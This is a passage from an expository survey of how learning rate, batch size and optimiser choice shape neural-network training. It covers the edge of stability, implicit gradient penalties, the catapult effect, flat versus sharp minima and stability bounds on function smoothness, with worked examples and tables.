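dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where w is the list of weights and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. Only one value, σ² = 2α/β, keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and it is the square of the tipping point in step 3. This equation is a central flow. It amounts to ordinary descent with a penalty on sharpness that switches on at the edge and is just strong enough to cancel progressive sharpening.

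The general version handles any number of eigenvalues at the limit. In full-batch experiments on several kinds of network, its predicted path stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, while gradient flow, the path of infinitesimally small steps, drifted away. It also explains how training can make progress while the loss jumps up and down. The loss along the smoothed path falls steadily, and the bouncing adds a fluctuating amount to it. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is the accuracy of these predictions. The general version does not yet cover SGD.

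Central flows take it as given that the sharpness stops at 2/η. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, looks for a reason why training must approach that value from any starting point. Let d be the length of a step and r the curvature of the loss along it, suitably averaged. Adding up the exact change in the loss over a whole run gives

sum of d²(2/η − r) = 2 × (starting loss − final loss)

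On the parabola with λ = 10 and η = 0.1, the single step has length 1 and the gap 2/η − r is 10. The loss falls by 5, so both sides equal 10. In a run that does not diverge, the right-hand side stays bounded, because the loss can neither fall below its minimum nor grow forever. If the steps stay large enough for the sum of d² to keep growing, the average curvature along them has to approach 2/η. This holds for any smooth loss that stays bounded during the run, not only for those of neural networks. It does not constrain runs whose steps shrink quickly to zero, such as those at very low learning rates, which can finish with curvature well below 2/η.

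Sharpness can differ from the curvature along the step. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network with full-batch gradient descent at five learning rates. Its typical sharpness at the edge ranged from 0.90 times 2/η at the lowest rate to 1.62 times at the highest. With AdaGrad, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, sharpness reached 21 times that optimiser's own predicted limit. Most of these differences between optimisers disappeared when they used the curvature along the actual update instead. The gap can also be small. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found a final sharpness between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η in 144 runs of a tiny transformer.

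The stability condition applies only to points where training settles, so sharpness can exceed 2/η earlier in training without contradicting it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simplified loss in which the sharpness is often above this limit during training but ends up just below it.

### Small batches, Adam and Muon

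With small batches, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, if it levels off at all. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that the batch sharpness settles at 2/η instead. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with larger gradients counting for more. In the two-example case with batches of one, the batch sharpness is (5³ + 15³)/(5² + 15²) = 14, while the full-batch sharpness is 10. If training holds the batch sharpness at 2/η, the full-batch sharpness has to be lower, and smaller batches widen the gap. Andreyev and Beneventano saw this in several types of network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

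SGD also oscillates because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. To tell the two kinds of oscillation apart, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or shrank the batch partway through a run. Before the batch sharpness reached 2/η, this only made the oscillation larger, but afterwards it made the loss shoot up. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) likewise warns that an oscillating loss is not enough to show that small-batch training is at the edge.

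Andreyev and Beneventano left open why SGD holds the full-batch sharpness down, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes an answer. One possible reason, based on the self-stabilisation equations, is that batch noise keeps x away from zero, so the push towards lower sharpness acts even before the sharpness reaches the limit.

Adam changes the limit in another way. Because it rescales each weight's step, what matters is the sharpness of the Hessian after the same rescaling, known as the preconditioned sharpness. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with full batches it settles at

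(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ controls how much of the previous steps Adam carries forward. At the common setting of 0.9, that is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising, because Adam can move into regions where the rescaling compensates for it. This matters for the stiffness experiments, which used Adam: their larger learning rates did not cap the ordinary sharpness at 2/η, so flat minima in the usual sense cannot simply be assumed to explain the results.

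A parabola only partly describes training with Muon. On a parabola with λ = 2/η, each gradient descent step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the previous step. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models of 22 million to 1 billion weights with a version of Muon without momentum. A measure of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off near 2/η. But steps that left the loss roughly unchanged were far from reversing each other, though less so with larger batches.

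### Does language-model pretraining reach the edge?

Measuring the Hessian of a large language model takes a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead measure the critical sharpness, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. They search for the smallest learning rate at which the next training update would raise the loss, then divide two by that rate. In small transformers trained with a warmup–stable–decay schedule, the preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate rose during warmup, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. In saved copies of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, the critical sharpness rose as training went on.

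Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models train at the edge of stability, using models of 43 million to 787 million weights (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*). At each of more than 3,000 checkpoints, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at several learning rates. In a typical case, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, so the real learning rate was close to the highest that the local curvature allowed.

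This held for much of training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, but less often at 256. It ended after a large enough cut in the learning rate, because the cut raised the limit and the sharpness did not reach the new limit before the run finished. At very high peak learning rates, training went far beyond the edge and ended with a higher loss.

Cai and colleagues first had to deal with negative curvature. Their models always had some directions in which the loss bends downwards. The multiplier 1 − ηλ is above 1 in those directions, so the simulation would diverge at any learning rate. The negative curvature also means that the weights were not at a minimum. Pretraining can run at the edge of stability without ever reaching the kind of stable minimum that the theorems describe.

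### What the limit leaves open

The limit rules out some minima but does not determine which of the others training reaches. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Of the four exact fits to two data points described earlier, this rules out the rescaled and V-shaped settings but allows the plain and split ones, which differ greatly in stiffness. The limit applies to weight settings, not to the functions they compute. Balancing the V-shaped network's input and output weights lowers its sharpness from 40.6 to about 5, so that function is still allowed. A higher rate would rule out more settings, but showing how this limits the function itself takes a separate argument.

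Linear stability is also a local property. Ma and Ying point out that it describes how SGD behaves near a minimum, not how it gets there. Even if a minimum is linearly stable, SGD may be unable to reach it from the starting weights. A network that starts above the limit does not always diverge, because it can jump to a flatter region and continue from there.

The limit can also stop mattering late in training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness fall towards the end, because the loss flattens as the network's predictions become more confident. Where the limit still applies, training at a constant learning rate may never settle. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) treats training at the edge as potentially chaotic, with the weights moving indefinitely within a bounded region. Theorems about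 stable minima do not apply to such a run unless a lower learning rate later lets it settle.

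## How does the learning rate steer training before it settles?

The 2/η limit restricts where training can settle, but many exact fits usually satisfy it. The path of a run determines which of them it reaches, and the learning rate changes that path from the first step.

### Finite steps add a gradient penalty

Gradient descent computes the gradient once per step and then moves in a straight line, so it drifts off the path of gradient flow, which turns continuously as the gradient changes. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) used backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, to look for a slightly different loss whose gradient flow the steps do follow.

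Write g for the gradient ∇L and H for the Hessian. Along the flow dθ/dt = −g, the velocity changes at the rate Hg. After time η the flow has reached

θ(η) = θ − ηg + ½η²Hg + …

A gradient descent step ends at exactly θ − ηg. To make the flow end there too, we can add −½ηHg to its velocity, which cancels the extra term. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so this correction equals −(η/4)∇‖g‖². To the next order in η, gradient descent therefore follows the gradient flow on

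L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Barrett and Dherin call this implicit gradient regularisation. It acts as a penalty on steep regions of the loss, and a larger learning rate makes the penalty stronger.

We can check the formula on L = ½θ² with η = 0.1. A gradient descent step multiplies θ by 0.9. Plain gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.9048. The corrected loss is 0.525θ², whose flow multiplies θ by e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.9003. The correction cuts the error in this factor from 0.0048 to 0.0003.

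The formula fails when steps start to overshoot. On the parabola with curvature 10, a learning rate of 0.19 multiplies the distance to the minimum by −0.9, while the corrected flow multiplies it by about 0.02. A flow on a parabola can't cross the minimum, so the penalty does not describe bouncing. Barrett and Dherin argue that the formula covers much of the range of learning rates people use. But full-batch training usually reaches the edge of stability, where the formula breaks down along the sharpest directions. It is more reliable early in training and along gentler directions.

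Rudoler and colleagues applied their method for recovering implicit penalties to this case and found the predicted dependence on η.

### Why the penalty changes the path more than the endpoint

The gradient is zero at an exact fit, so the penalty is zero there too. Every exact fit of the original loss is therefore still a minimum of the corrected loss, and the penalty has no further effect once training reaches one. Barrett and Dherin point out that the penalty also doesn't help training escape a poor local minimum. But while the errors are still large, it changes the path of training, which can then reach the surface of exact fits at a different point.

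Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with the model f(x) = a·b·x. Suppose that the only training point is (1, 1), so every pair with ab = 1 fits exactly. The sharpness at such a fit is a² + b², which is lowest, at 2, when a = b = 1. With r = 1 − ab for the remaining error, a step is

a ← a + ηrb,  b ← b + ηra

Squaring and subtracting gives

a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

Gradient flow never changes a² − b², the imbalance between the weights. Finite steps shrink it, mostly while the error is large, and stop once r is zero. These are the results of starting at a = 3, b = 1:

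| Learning rate | Largest stable sharpness (2/η) | Final a² − b² | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | No limit | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

A sharpness of 8.2 would have been stable at all three rates, so the flatter endpoints come from the path training took, not from the stability limit. All three runs end with the same function, f(x) = x, so in this model the learning rate changes only how the weights represent it.

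Larger networks behave in a similar way. Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among the networks that fit the training images exactly, those trained at larger rates had smaller gradients at the point of best test accuracy. The loss surface near that point also stayed shallower when the researchers added noise to the weights.

### What small batches add

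The calculation above is for full-batch gradient descent. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended it to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They assumed that each epoch uses every example once, in random order, and averaged over the possible orders. When the batch size B is much smaller than the training set, the average path follows the flow on approximately

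L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) Γ

Here Γ is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and the full gradient. It is large where the examples' gradients point in different directions.

The two examples from the stability calculation have losses with curvatures 5 and 15 and a shared minimum at 0. Their gradients are 5x and 15x, which average to a full gradient of 10x. The first penalty is then η/4 times 100x², and with batches of one the second is η/4 times 25x². Both are zero at x = 0. More generally, Γ is zero wherever the network fits every example exactly. If the network can't do this, individual gradients remain even at the minimum of L, so the second penalty is nonzero there and can move the minimum.

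Noise in the updates also depends on the ratio η/B. The random part of one SGD step has variance proportional to η²/B. Halving η doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same stretch of gradient flow, so the variance added over that stretch is proportional to η/B. Many researchers call this ratio the temperature of SGD, by analogy with random particle motion. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Smith and colleagues found that an image classifier reached similar test accuracy at different batch sizes when η/B was the same, as long as the batches were not too large. For very large batches, the first penalty dominates and the ratio no longer matters.

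The noise and penalty explanations therefore predict the same scaling, which makes them hard to tell apart. Smith and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing each SGD step with n smaller steps on the same batch. To first order, this leaves the noise unchanged but weakens the implicit penalty by a factor of n. On CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with n = 16, so the temperature alone did not explain the benefit for this network.

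They also added the penalty to the loss and trained at a low learning rate of 1/512. Test accuracy improved, and the best coefficient for the penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it. This agreement is better than expected from the derivation, which assumes that the learning rate η times the number of steps in an epoch is small. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and η = 1/64, that product is about 24.

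### The catapult effect

Backward error analysis covers small to moderate learning rates. A different mechanism applies when the learning rate is too high for the sharpness at the starting weights. Training on a parabola would then diverge, but Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) showed in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* that a neural network can recover. They named this the catapult effect.

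Their simplest example is a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and no ReLU, trained on the single point x = 1, y = 0. Let f be the network's output at that point and λ the single entry of its tangent kernel, which equals the sharpness at an exact fit. Gradient descent changes them by

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If the network is infinitely wide, the terms divided by n vanish. λ then stays constant, and f grows forever if ηλ is above 2. In a finite network f grows until f²/n is no longer negligible. As long as ηλ is below 4, the second equation then pushes λ down. Here is a run with n = 100, η = 1.5 and a starting λ of 2, which is above the limit of 2/1.5 = 1.33:

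| Step | f | Loss (½f²) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 6.98 | 1.93 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 17.3 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 9.99 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

During the catapult, the loss rises to about 35 times its starting value, the sharpness falls below the limit, and training converges to a much flatter minimum. This resembles self-stabilisation at the edge of stability, where oscillations also lower the sharpness, but the catapult happens in one burst at the start of training.

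With λ₀ for the initial value of λ, training in this model falls into three ranges:

- Below 2/λ₀, the sharpness barely changes. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.
- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the catapult occurs.
- Above 4/λ₀, training diverges.

In experiments with deeper ReLU networks, the upper end was about 12/λ₀ instead, and the difference was not fully explained. The loss spike lasted fewer than ten steps. In theory, its length grows with the logarithm of the width, because f must reach about √n before λ changes much. The boundary at 2/λ₀ becomes sharper as networks get wider, according to the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), which compare it to a phase transition in physics.

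These experiments used squared loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also found a catapult in linear networks trained with two common classification losses. The catapult depended on how well a straight boundary could separate the classes.

Ending training in a flatter region of the loss did not always improve test accuracy. When Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a convolutional network at different learning rates η, keeping η × steps the same, test accuracy stayed roughly constant and did not track their measure of curvature.

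The learning rate can affect a run early in training even if the run starts below the limit. In 2020, Jastrzebski and colleagues used "break-even point" for the moment early in training after which SGD starts to hold down the curvature of the loss and the variance of the gradient. A higher learning rate brings this moment forward because it lowers the limit that the rising sharpness reaches. Barrett and Dherin suggest that their gradient penalty helps steer training towards flatter regions at this point, with batch noise probably contributing too. The effect of a high rate may therefore depend heavily on the first part of the run.

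### Does noise lead to flatter or sharper minima?

A common argument is that SGD noise favours flat regions because the noise is stronger where the loss is sharper, so random steps throw the weights out of narrow valleys more often than out of wide ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD, saved the weights at various times, and continued from each saved copy with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise and so descends into whichever valley the weights were in.

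Copies from later in training ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. Copies from after a certain time, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all ended at nearly the same solution, judging by which test images they got wrong. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500. A larger ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) delayed freezing, even after allowing for the different step lengths, and led to flatter endpoints. They attribute this to a longer period in which the weights can hop between valleys. As the valleys become flatter, the noise weakens and the hopping stops.

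The evidence for flatness is stronger than that for better predictions, since test accuracy varied only slightly across the settings. Part of the flattening came from rescaling ReLU weights, which does not change the function. Yang and colleagues argue that the rescaling affects all the copies similarly.

In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion for deep networks without ReLU that learn a linear rule from noisy labels. Among the weight settings that minimise the loss, they look for the one that also minimises Smith and colleagues' penalty on batch gradients. With SGD, this penalty can differ between minima because label noise keeps the individual gradients from vanishing. The penalty for full-batch gradient descent is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't favour any of them.

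Consider a network with two outputs, f₁ and f₂, whose labels have independent noise with variances s₁² and s₂². At the minimum, the remaining errors are just this noise. Write G₁ and G₂ for the average squared lengths of the two outputs' weight-gradients. Then

gradient fluctuation = s₁²G₁ + s₂²G₂

sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues = G₁ + G₂

Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the sum of the eigenvalues. If the two outputs have equal noise variance, this sum is proportional to the fluctuation, and SGD ends at the flattest minimum. If the variances differ, SGD can lower the fluctuation by shrinking the gradient of the noisier output and letting the other output's gradient grow.

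Their formula gives the following values for a two-layer network that learns to copy two independent inputs, with noise variances of 1 and 100:

| Quantity | Flattest minimum | Minimum that SGD selects |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ (quiet output) | 4 | 15.8 |
| G₂ (noisy output) | 4 | 3.0 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 8 | 18.7 |
| Gradient fluctuation | 404 | 313 |

SGD ends at a minimum more than twice as sharp as necessary, and a larger difference in noise can make it arbitrarily sharp. Xu and colleagues found the same trend in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched a run from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped.

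The two accounts seem to differ in how they assume the noise relates to the Hessian. Yang and colleagues assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian, or at least grows with it, so sharp directions are always noisy. That follows if the errors are equally large on every output. Xu and colleagues let the errors differ between outputs, so a direction can be sharp but have little noise. With a single output, the difference disappears. This fits an earlier result by Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), who added fresh noise to the labels at every step (*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*). Even at zero training error, this left a penalty on the squared gradients of the output with respect to the weights, which is the same as a penalty on the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

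The two 2026 papers also study different stages of training, so both sets of findings could hold in one run. Yang and colleagues track jumps between separate valleys early on, while Xu and colleagues calculate where training ends at a vanishingly small learning rate. Xu and colleagues expect unequal noise to be common in language models, because some words are much easier to predict than others. They leave open whether the sharpening persists at high learning rates, where the 2/η limit would also restrain it.

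### From flat weights to a smoother function

In the models with exact formulas above, every exact fit computes the same function. We can use these models to study how the learning rate affects flatness, but not whether it changes what the network learns. For that, we need a measure of the function itself.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) propose a measure called geometric complexity in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. It is the squared slope of the output with respect to the input, averaged over the training points. In the two-point example from the start, the straight line has slope 1 at both points, so its geometric complexity is 1. The V-shaped function has slopes of −2 and 4, so its geometric complexity is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

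Dherin and colleagues proved that small weight-gradients limit the input slope. The reason is easiest to see for a network with a single first-layer weight w and a bias b, in which the input enters only through wx + b. Let s be the slope of the output with respect to wx + b. The gradient with respect to w and b has squared length s²(x² + 1), and the squared slope with respect to the input is s²w². Dividing one by the other gives

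(input slope)² = (squared gradient for w and b) × w²/(1 + x²)

A penalty that shrinks the weight gradients therefore also shrinks the input slope, unless the weights grow enough to offset it. For deeper networks, the equality becomes an upper bound that includes a similar factor for each layer.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with SGD, and all the runs reached zero training loss. Higher learning rates gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy, and so did smaller batches. The pattern also appeared with momentum and with Adam. This supports the idea that larger rates give smoother functions in deep networks as well as shallow ones. However, geometric complexity measures the slope only at the training points, so a function could be flat at each point and steep in between. It also ignores bending. Volhejn and Lampert's finding that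 SGD does not minimise steepness is compatible with these results, because a larger rate can lower the steepness without bringing it near the minimum.

The penalty also has a link to stiffness. The full gradient is the average of the examples' gradients, so

‖∇L‖² = (1/n²) × the sum of gⱼ·gₖ over all pairs of examples

The pairs include each example with itself. In the two-weight model from the stiffness section, both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the squared length of their average is 0.8. If they were perpendicular, it would be 0.5. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the gradients shorter or less aligned, and making them less aligned would lower stiffness. This could explain why a larger learning rate might make updates more local, as Fort and colleagues report in their revised paper. Dherin and colleagues treat the alignment terms as a complication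 for their own argument and do not test what happens to them. The mechanism would also be weaker for very small batches, and with a batch of one the penalty has no alignment terms.

Noise can influence the function in this way only if the network is not too close to a linear model of its weights. In the lazy regime, which very wide networks approach, the weights move so little that the output is approximately

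f(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point and f₀ is the function there. The weight-gradient ∇f₀(x) is fixed, so every exact fit has the same Hessian and there are no flatter minima to find. Borovykh (2019) shows in *Analytic expressions for the output evolution of a deep neural network* that noise in this regime keeps the network from fitting the data fully but does not change the Hessian. Once the weights have moved far enough for the gradients to change, noise of the right size and direction can lower it.

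Borovykh checked this with five-layer networks that predicted a noisy sine wave and daily temperatures in Melbourne. After 500 steps in the lazy regime, adding noise left the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues unchanged. After 10,000 steps, when the linear approximation was less accurate, more noise gave a smaller sum and slightly better predictions. These experiments are small and measure smoothness mainly with respect to the weights. Noise made the minimum flatter in them, but the claim that a flatter minimum gives a smoother function of the input rests on arguments such as Dherin and colleagues'.

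## Why do larger learning rates give smoother functions in shallow networks?

For deep networks, the claim that a larger learning rate gives a smoother function rests on upper bounds and experiments. For networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons there is a theorem. Mulayoff and colleagues call an exact fit f stable at learning rate η if at least one weight setting for f is a linearly stable minimum of the squared loss. They proved that every stable fit satisfies

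∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

Here f″ is the second derivative of f, and g is a weight that depends only on the training inputs. Since f consists of straight segments, f″ is zero except at the knots, and the integral is the sum over the knots of the size of each slope change times the value of g there. The right-hand side is 9.5 at η = 0.1, 1.5 at η = 0.5 and zero at η = 2, so a larger learning rate allows less bending. The theorem holds for SGD at any batch size and from any starting weights.

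The theorem gives only an upper bound on roughness. A run that settles at a high learning rate must therefore end in a smooth function, though a run at a low rate may end in one too.

### How much each bend counts

To find g at a point x, take the training inputs to the right of x. Let P be the fraction of all training inputs that lie there, D their average distance from x, and m their mean. Compute

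P² × D × √(1 + m²)

g(x) is the smaller of this result and the same quantity computed for the inputs to the left. Near the middle of the data, both sides contain many points at a fair distance, so g is large. Towards either end, one side has few points, so g is small. Beyond the last training point g is zero, so the theorem places no limit on how the function behaves there.

Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the targets are |x|, that is 2, 1, 1 and 2. At x = 0, each side holds half the points at an average distance of 1.5, and their mean is 1.5 or −1.5. So

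g(0) = ¼ × 1.5 × √(1 + 2.25) ≈ 0.676

At x = 1.5 only one point lies to the right, at distance 0.5, and

g(1.5) = 1/16 × 0.5 × √(1 + 4) ≈ 0.070

A knot at 1.5 can therefore change the slope nearly ten times as much as a knot at 0 while adding the same amount to the weighted total. The weight also jumps at each training point, because the number of points on either side changes there. It is about 0.140 just outside 1 and −1.

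The table compares three functions that fit all four points exactly. The flat-bottomed function stays at 1 between −1 and 1 and climbs to 2 at either end. The peaked one rises from 1 to 3 at x = 0 and comes back down. Both have knots just outside ±1.

| Function | Slope changes | Total slope change | Weighted total | Highest η the theorem permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 3 near −1, 4 at 0, 3 near 1 | 10 | 3.54 | 0.25 |
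| \|x\| | 2 at 0 | 2 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| Flat-bottomed | 1 near −1, 1 near 1 | 2 | 0.28 | 1.28 |

As η rises, the peaked function drops out first, then |x|. The last two functions bend by the same total amount, but |x| bends only where g is largest.

Staying below these limits is necessary for stability but not sufficient, so the true limits can be lower. The obvious network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has sharpness 3.90 and is stable up to η = 0.51, close to the theorem's 0.54. For the flat-bottomed function, a network with well-balanced weights has sharpness 1.81 and is stable up to about 1.1. At η = 0.8, gradient descent can therefore settle on the flat-bottomed function, but it cannot settle on |x| with any number of neurons or any choice of weights.

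In the two-point example, balancing the weights of the V-shaped function was enough to keep it stable at η = 0.1. The function's slope changes by 6 at x = 1.5, where g is 0.177 for that data, so its weighted total is 1.06. By the theorem, no choice of weights can make it stable above η = 0.64.

The numbers depend on the units of the data. If we multiply the four inputs by 10 and keep the same targets, the highest permitted rate for the stretched version of |x| falls from 0.54 to about 0.085. A learning rate of 0.1 can therefore constrain the function strongly on one dataset and hardly at all on another.

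### Why the bound holds

The proof has to get from sharpness, which belongs to the weights, to bending, which belongs to the function. It starts from the Hessian at an exact fit, which is the average of ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ over the training points. For any direction v of length one, the curvature along v is the average of (v·∇f(xⱼ))². An average of squares is never less than the square of the average. If v points along the average gradient, this gives

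sharpness ≥ |average of ∇f(xⱼ)|²

The next step is to work out that squared length. The output constant c has gradient 1 at every point, so it contributes 1. Now take a neuron a·ReLU(wx + b) that is active on a fraction P of the inputs, with D and m defined as before but measured from its knot. Its three average gradients have sizes |w|PD for a, |aPm| for w and |a|P for b. Their squares add up to

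w²P²D² + a²P²(1 + m²) ≥ 2|aw| × P²D√(1 + m²)

The inequality is the familiar p² + q² ≥ 2pq. It removes the rescaling problem, since multiplying a by 10 and dividing w and b by 10 alters the left-hand side but leaves the right-hand side alone. On the right, |aw| is the slope change at the knot, and P²D√(1 + m²) is at least g there. Adding up all the neurons gives

sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx

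for every weight setting that computes f. (If several neurons share a knot, their slope changes may partly cancel in f, which only makes the left side larger.) A stable minimum has sharpness at most 2/η, the limit from the single-weight calculation. Combining the two inequalities and rearranging gives the theorem. The −1/2 comes from the output constant, whose contribution alone rules out any rate above 2.

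For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on the four points, the squared length of the average gradient is 3.75. This is between the theorem's lower bound of 3.70 and the true sharpness of 3.90, so the bound is close to the true value in this example.

The proof assumes that the loss has second derivatives, which don't exist when a knot sits exactly on a training point. Mulayoff and colleagues point out that very large learning rates leave only very smooth fits, which tend to have their knots on the data. The flat-bottomed function is an example, since its natural knots are at −1 and 1. They prove a second version of the bound for this case, under a somewhat stricter definition of stability. It adds a correction to the right-hand side that grows with the ratio of surplus neurons (those beyond the minimum needed for f) to training points. The correction is small for mildly overparameterised networks but can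 dominate the bound for very wide ones.

### Does training come close to the ceiling?

The ceiling affects the learned function only if training gets near it. In the experiment that tripled η near an exact fit, the second fit was smoother than the first, and the second derivative had shrunk most where g was large.

Mulayoff and colleagues also trained the network from one starting point at a range of constant learning rates. The sharpness at the end of training was close to 2/η, as the edge of stability would predict. For each run, they then calculated the sharpness of the flattest possible network for the learned function, which was close to the theorem's lower bound at every rate. At large rates, both were also close to the sharpness that training had reached, so the 2/η ceiling on sharpness was the main limit on the function. At small rates, the trained network was sharper than the flattest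 network for the same function.

The learned functions behaved as expected from g. Even at a very small learning rate, the second derivative was low where g was high. As the rate grew, the function flattened, first in the middle of the data. At the largest rate, it was flat in the centre but still bent noticeably outside the range of the training inputs.

*Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) applies the same weighted measure to variational training, in which a network learns a probability distribution over its weights and estimates each gradient from M random draws. With three training points, 100 neurons and η fixed at 0.05, the learned functions became rougher as M increased and the steps became less noisy. This fits the stricter stability limit that batch noise imposes, but the experiment is tiny and varies the noise rather than the learning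 rate.

### Many inputs

With one input, a ReLU neuron bends the function at a point. With d inputs it creases the function along a flat surface of dimension d − 1, called a hyperplane: a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three. Nacson and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. Write each neuron as a·ReLU(v·x − b), where v has length one. Then at any stable fit whose creases avoid the training points,

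Σ |aᵢ| g(vᵢ, bᵢ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The weight g(v, b) has the same form as before. It depends on how many training points lie on each side of the crease, how far they are from it, and where their mean is. The sum can also be written as an integral of |Δf| times another weight, ρ(x), where the Laplacian Δf is the sum of the function's second derivatives along each input direction. The weight ρ can be negative in places, but its integral over any hyperplane is never negative, so no crease reduces the sum.

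For data spread evenly in all directions around the origin, such as Gaussian data, g is largest for creases through the origin and decreases with distance from it. A larger learning rate should therefore push neurons' creases away from the origin. Nacson and colleagues tested this by training 40 neurons on 100 random points in 20 dimensions with random targets. The overall size of the biases, which set how far out the creases lie, grew with η. They also trained 200 neurons with SGD and the squared loss to classify 512 images of handwritten zeros and ones. As η rose, the lower bound on sharpness fell and accuracy on new images improved.

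The extension has a consequence that the one-input case does not show. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, given enough neurons. They cannot always do so stably. Consider the pyramid

p(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|)

for two or more inputs, with training points all around it. Nacson and colleagues proved that its weighted total is infinite. Roughly, the creases of a pyramid come to an end, while a single neuron's crease runs on forever, so a shallow network has to cancel the excess with more and more neurons. They also showed that if a series of shallow networks with bounded totals approaches some function, that function has a bounded total too. So at any fixed learning rate, however low, stable networks with one hidden layer cannot get arbitrarily close to the pyramid.

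A network with two hidden layers can represent this function exactly. The first layer computes the absolute values as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), and a single neuron in the second layer computes the function from them. This network is stable at a fixed learning rate, and gradient descent reached it in a test run. Since it violates the inequality, the same inequality cannot hold for deeper networks. Any theorem about smoothness in deep networks will need a different measure.

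The ceiling still allows many functions. Nacson and colleagues proved that when the number of inputs, d, is odd, stable shallow networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth function at some fixed learning rate. Here, "sufficiently smooth" means having d + 1 well-behaved derivatives, a requirement that gets stricter as d grows. The ceiling is also weaker in high dimensions, because a crease that cuts off a single training point can have a tiny weight.

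### Slopes at the training points

The link that Ma and Ying found between flat minima and input gradients also covers deep networks. In full, their inequality is

|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W₁‖ / |x|) × |∇_W₁ f|

where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and ‖W₁‖ is the most that it can stretch a vector. Now square both sides and average over the training points. At an exact fit, the average squared weight-gradient is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so

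average |∇ₓf|² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest |x|²) × sum of eigenvalues

If we measure flatness by this sum, a flat minimum must therefore have gentle slopes at the training points. Dherin and colleagues' result on geometric complexity, described earlier, relies on the same structure and uses all the layers. This inequality limits how steep the function is, while the one-input theorem limits how much it bends. For example, the line f(x) = 100x has a weighted total of zero in the theorem because it never bends, but its slope is 100 everywhere.

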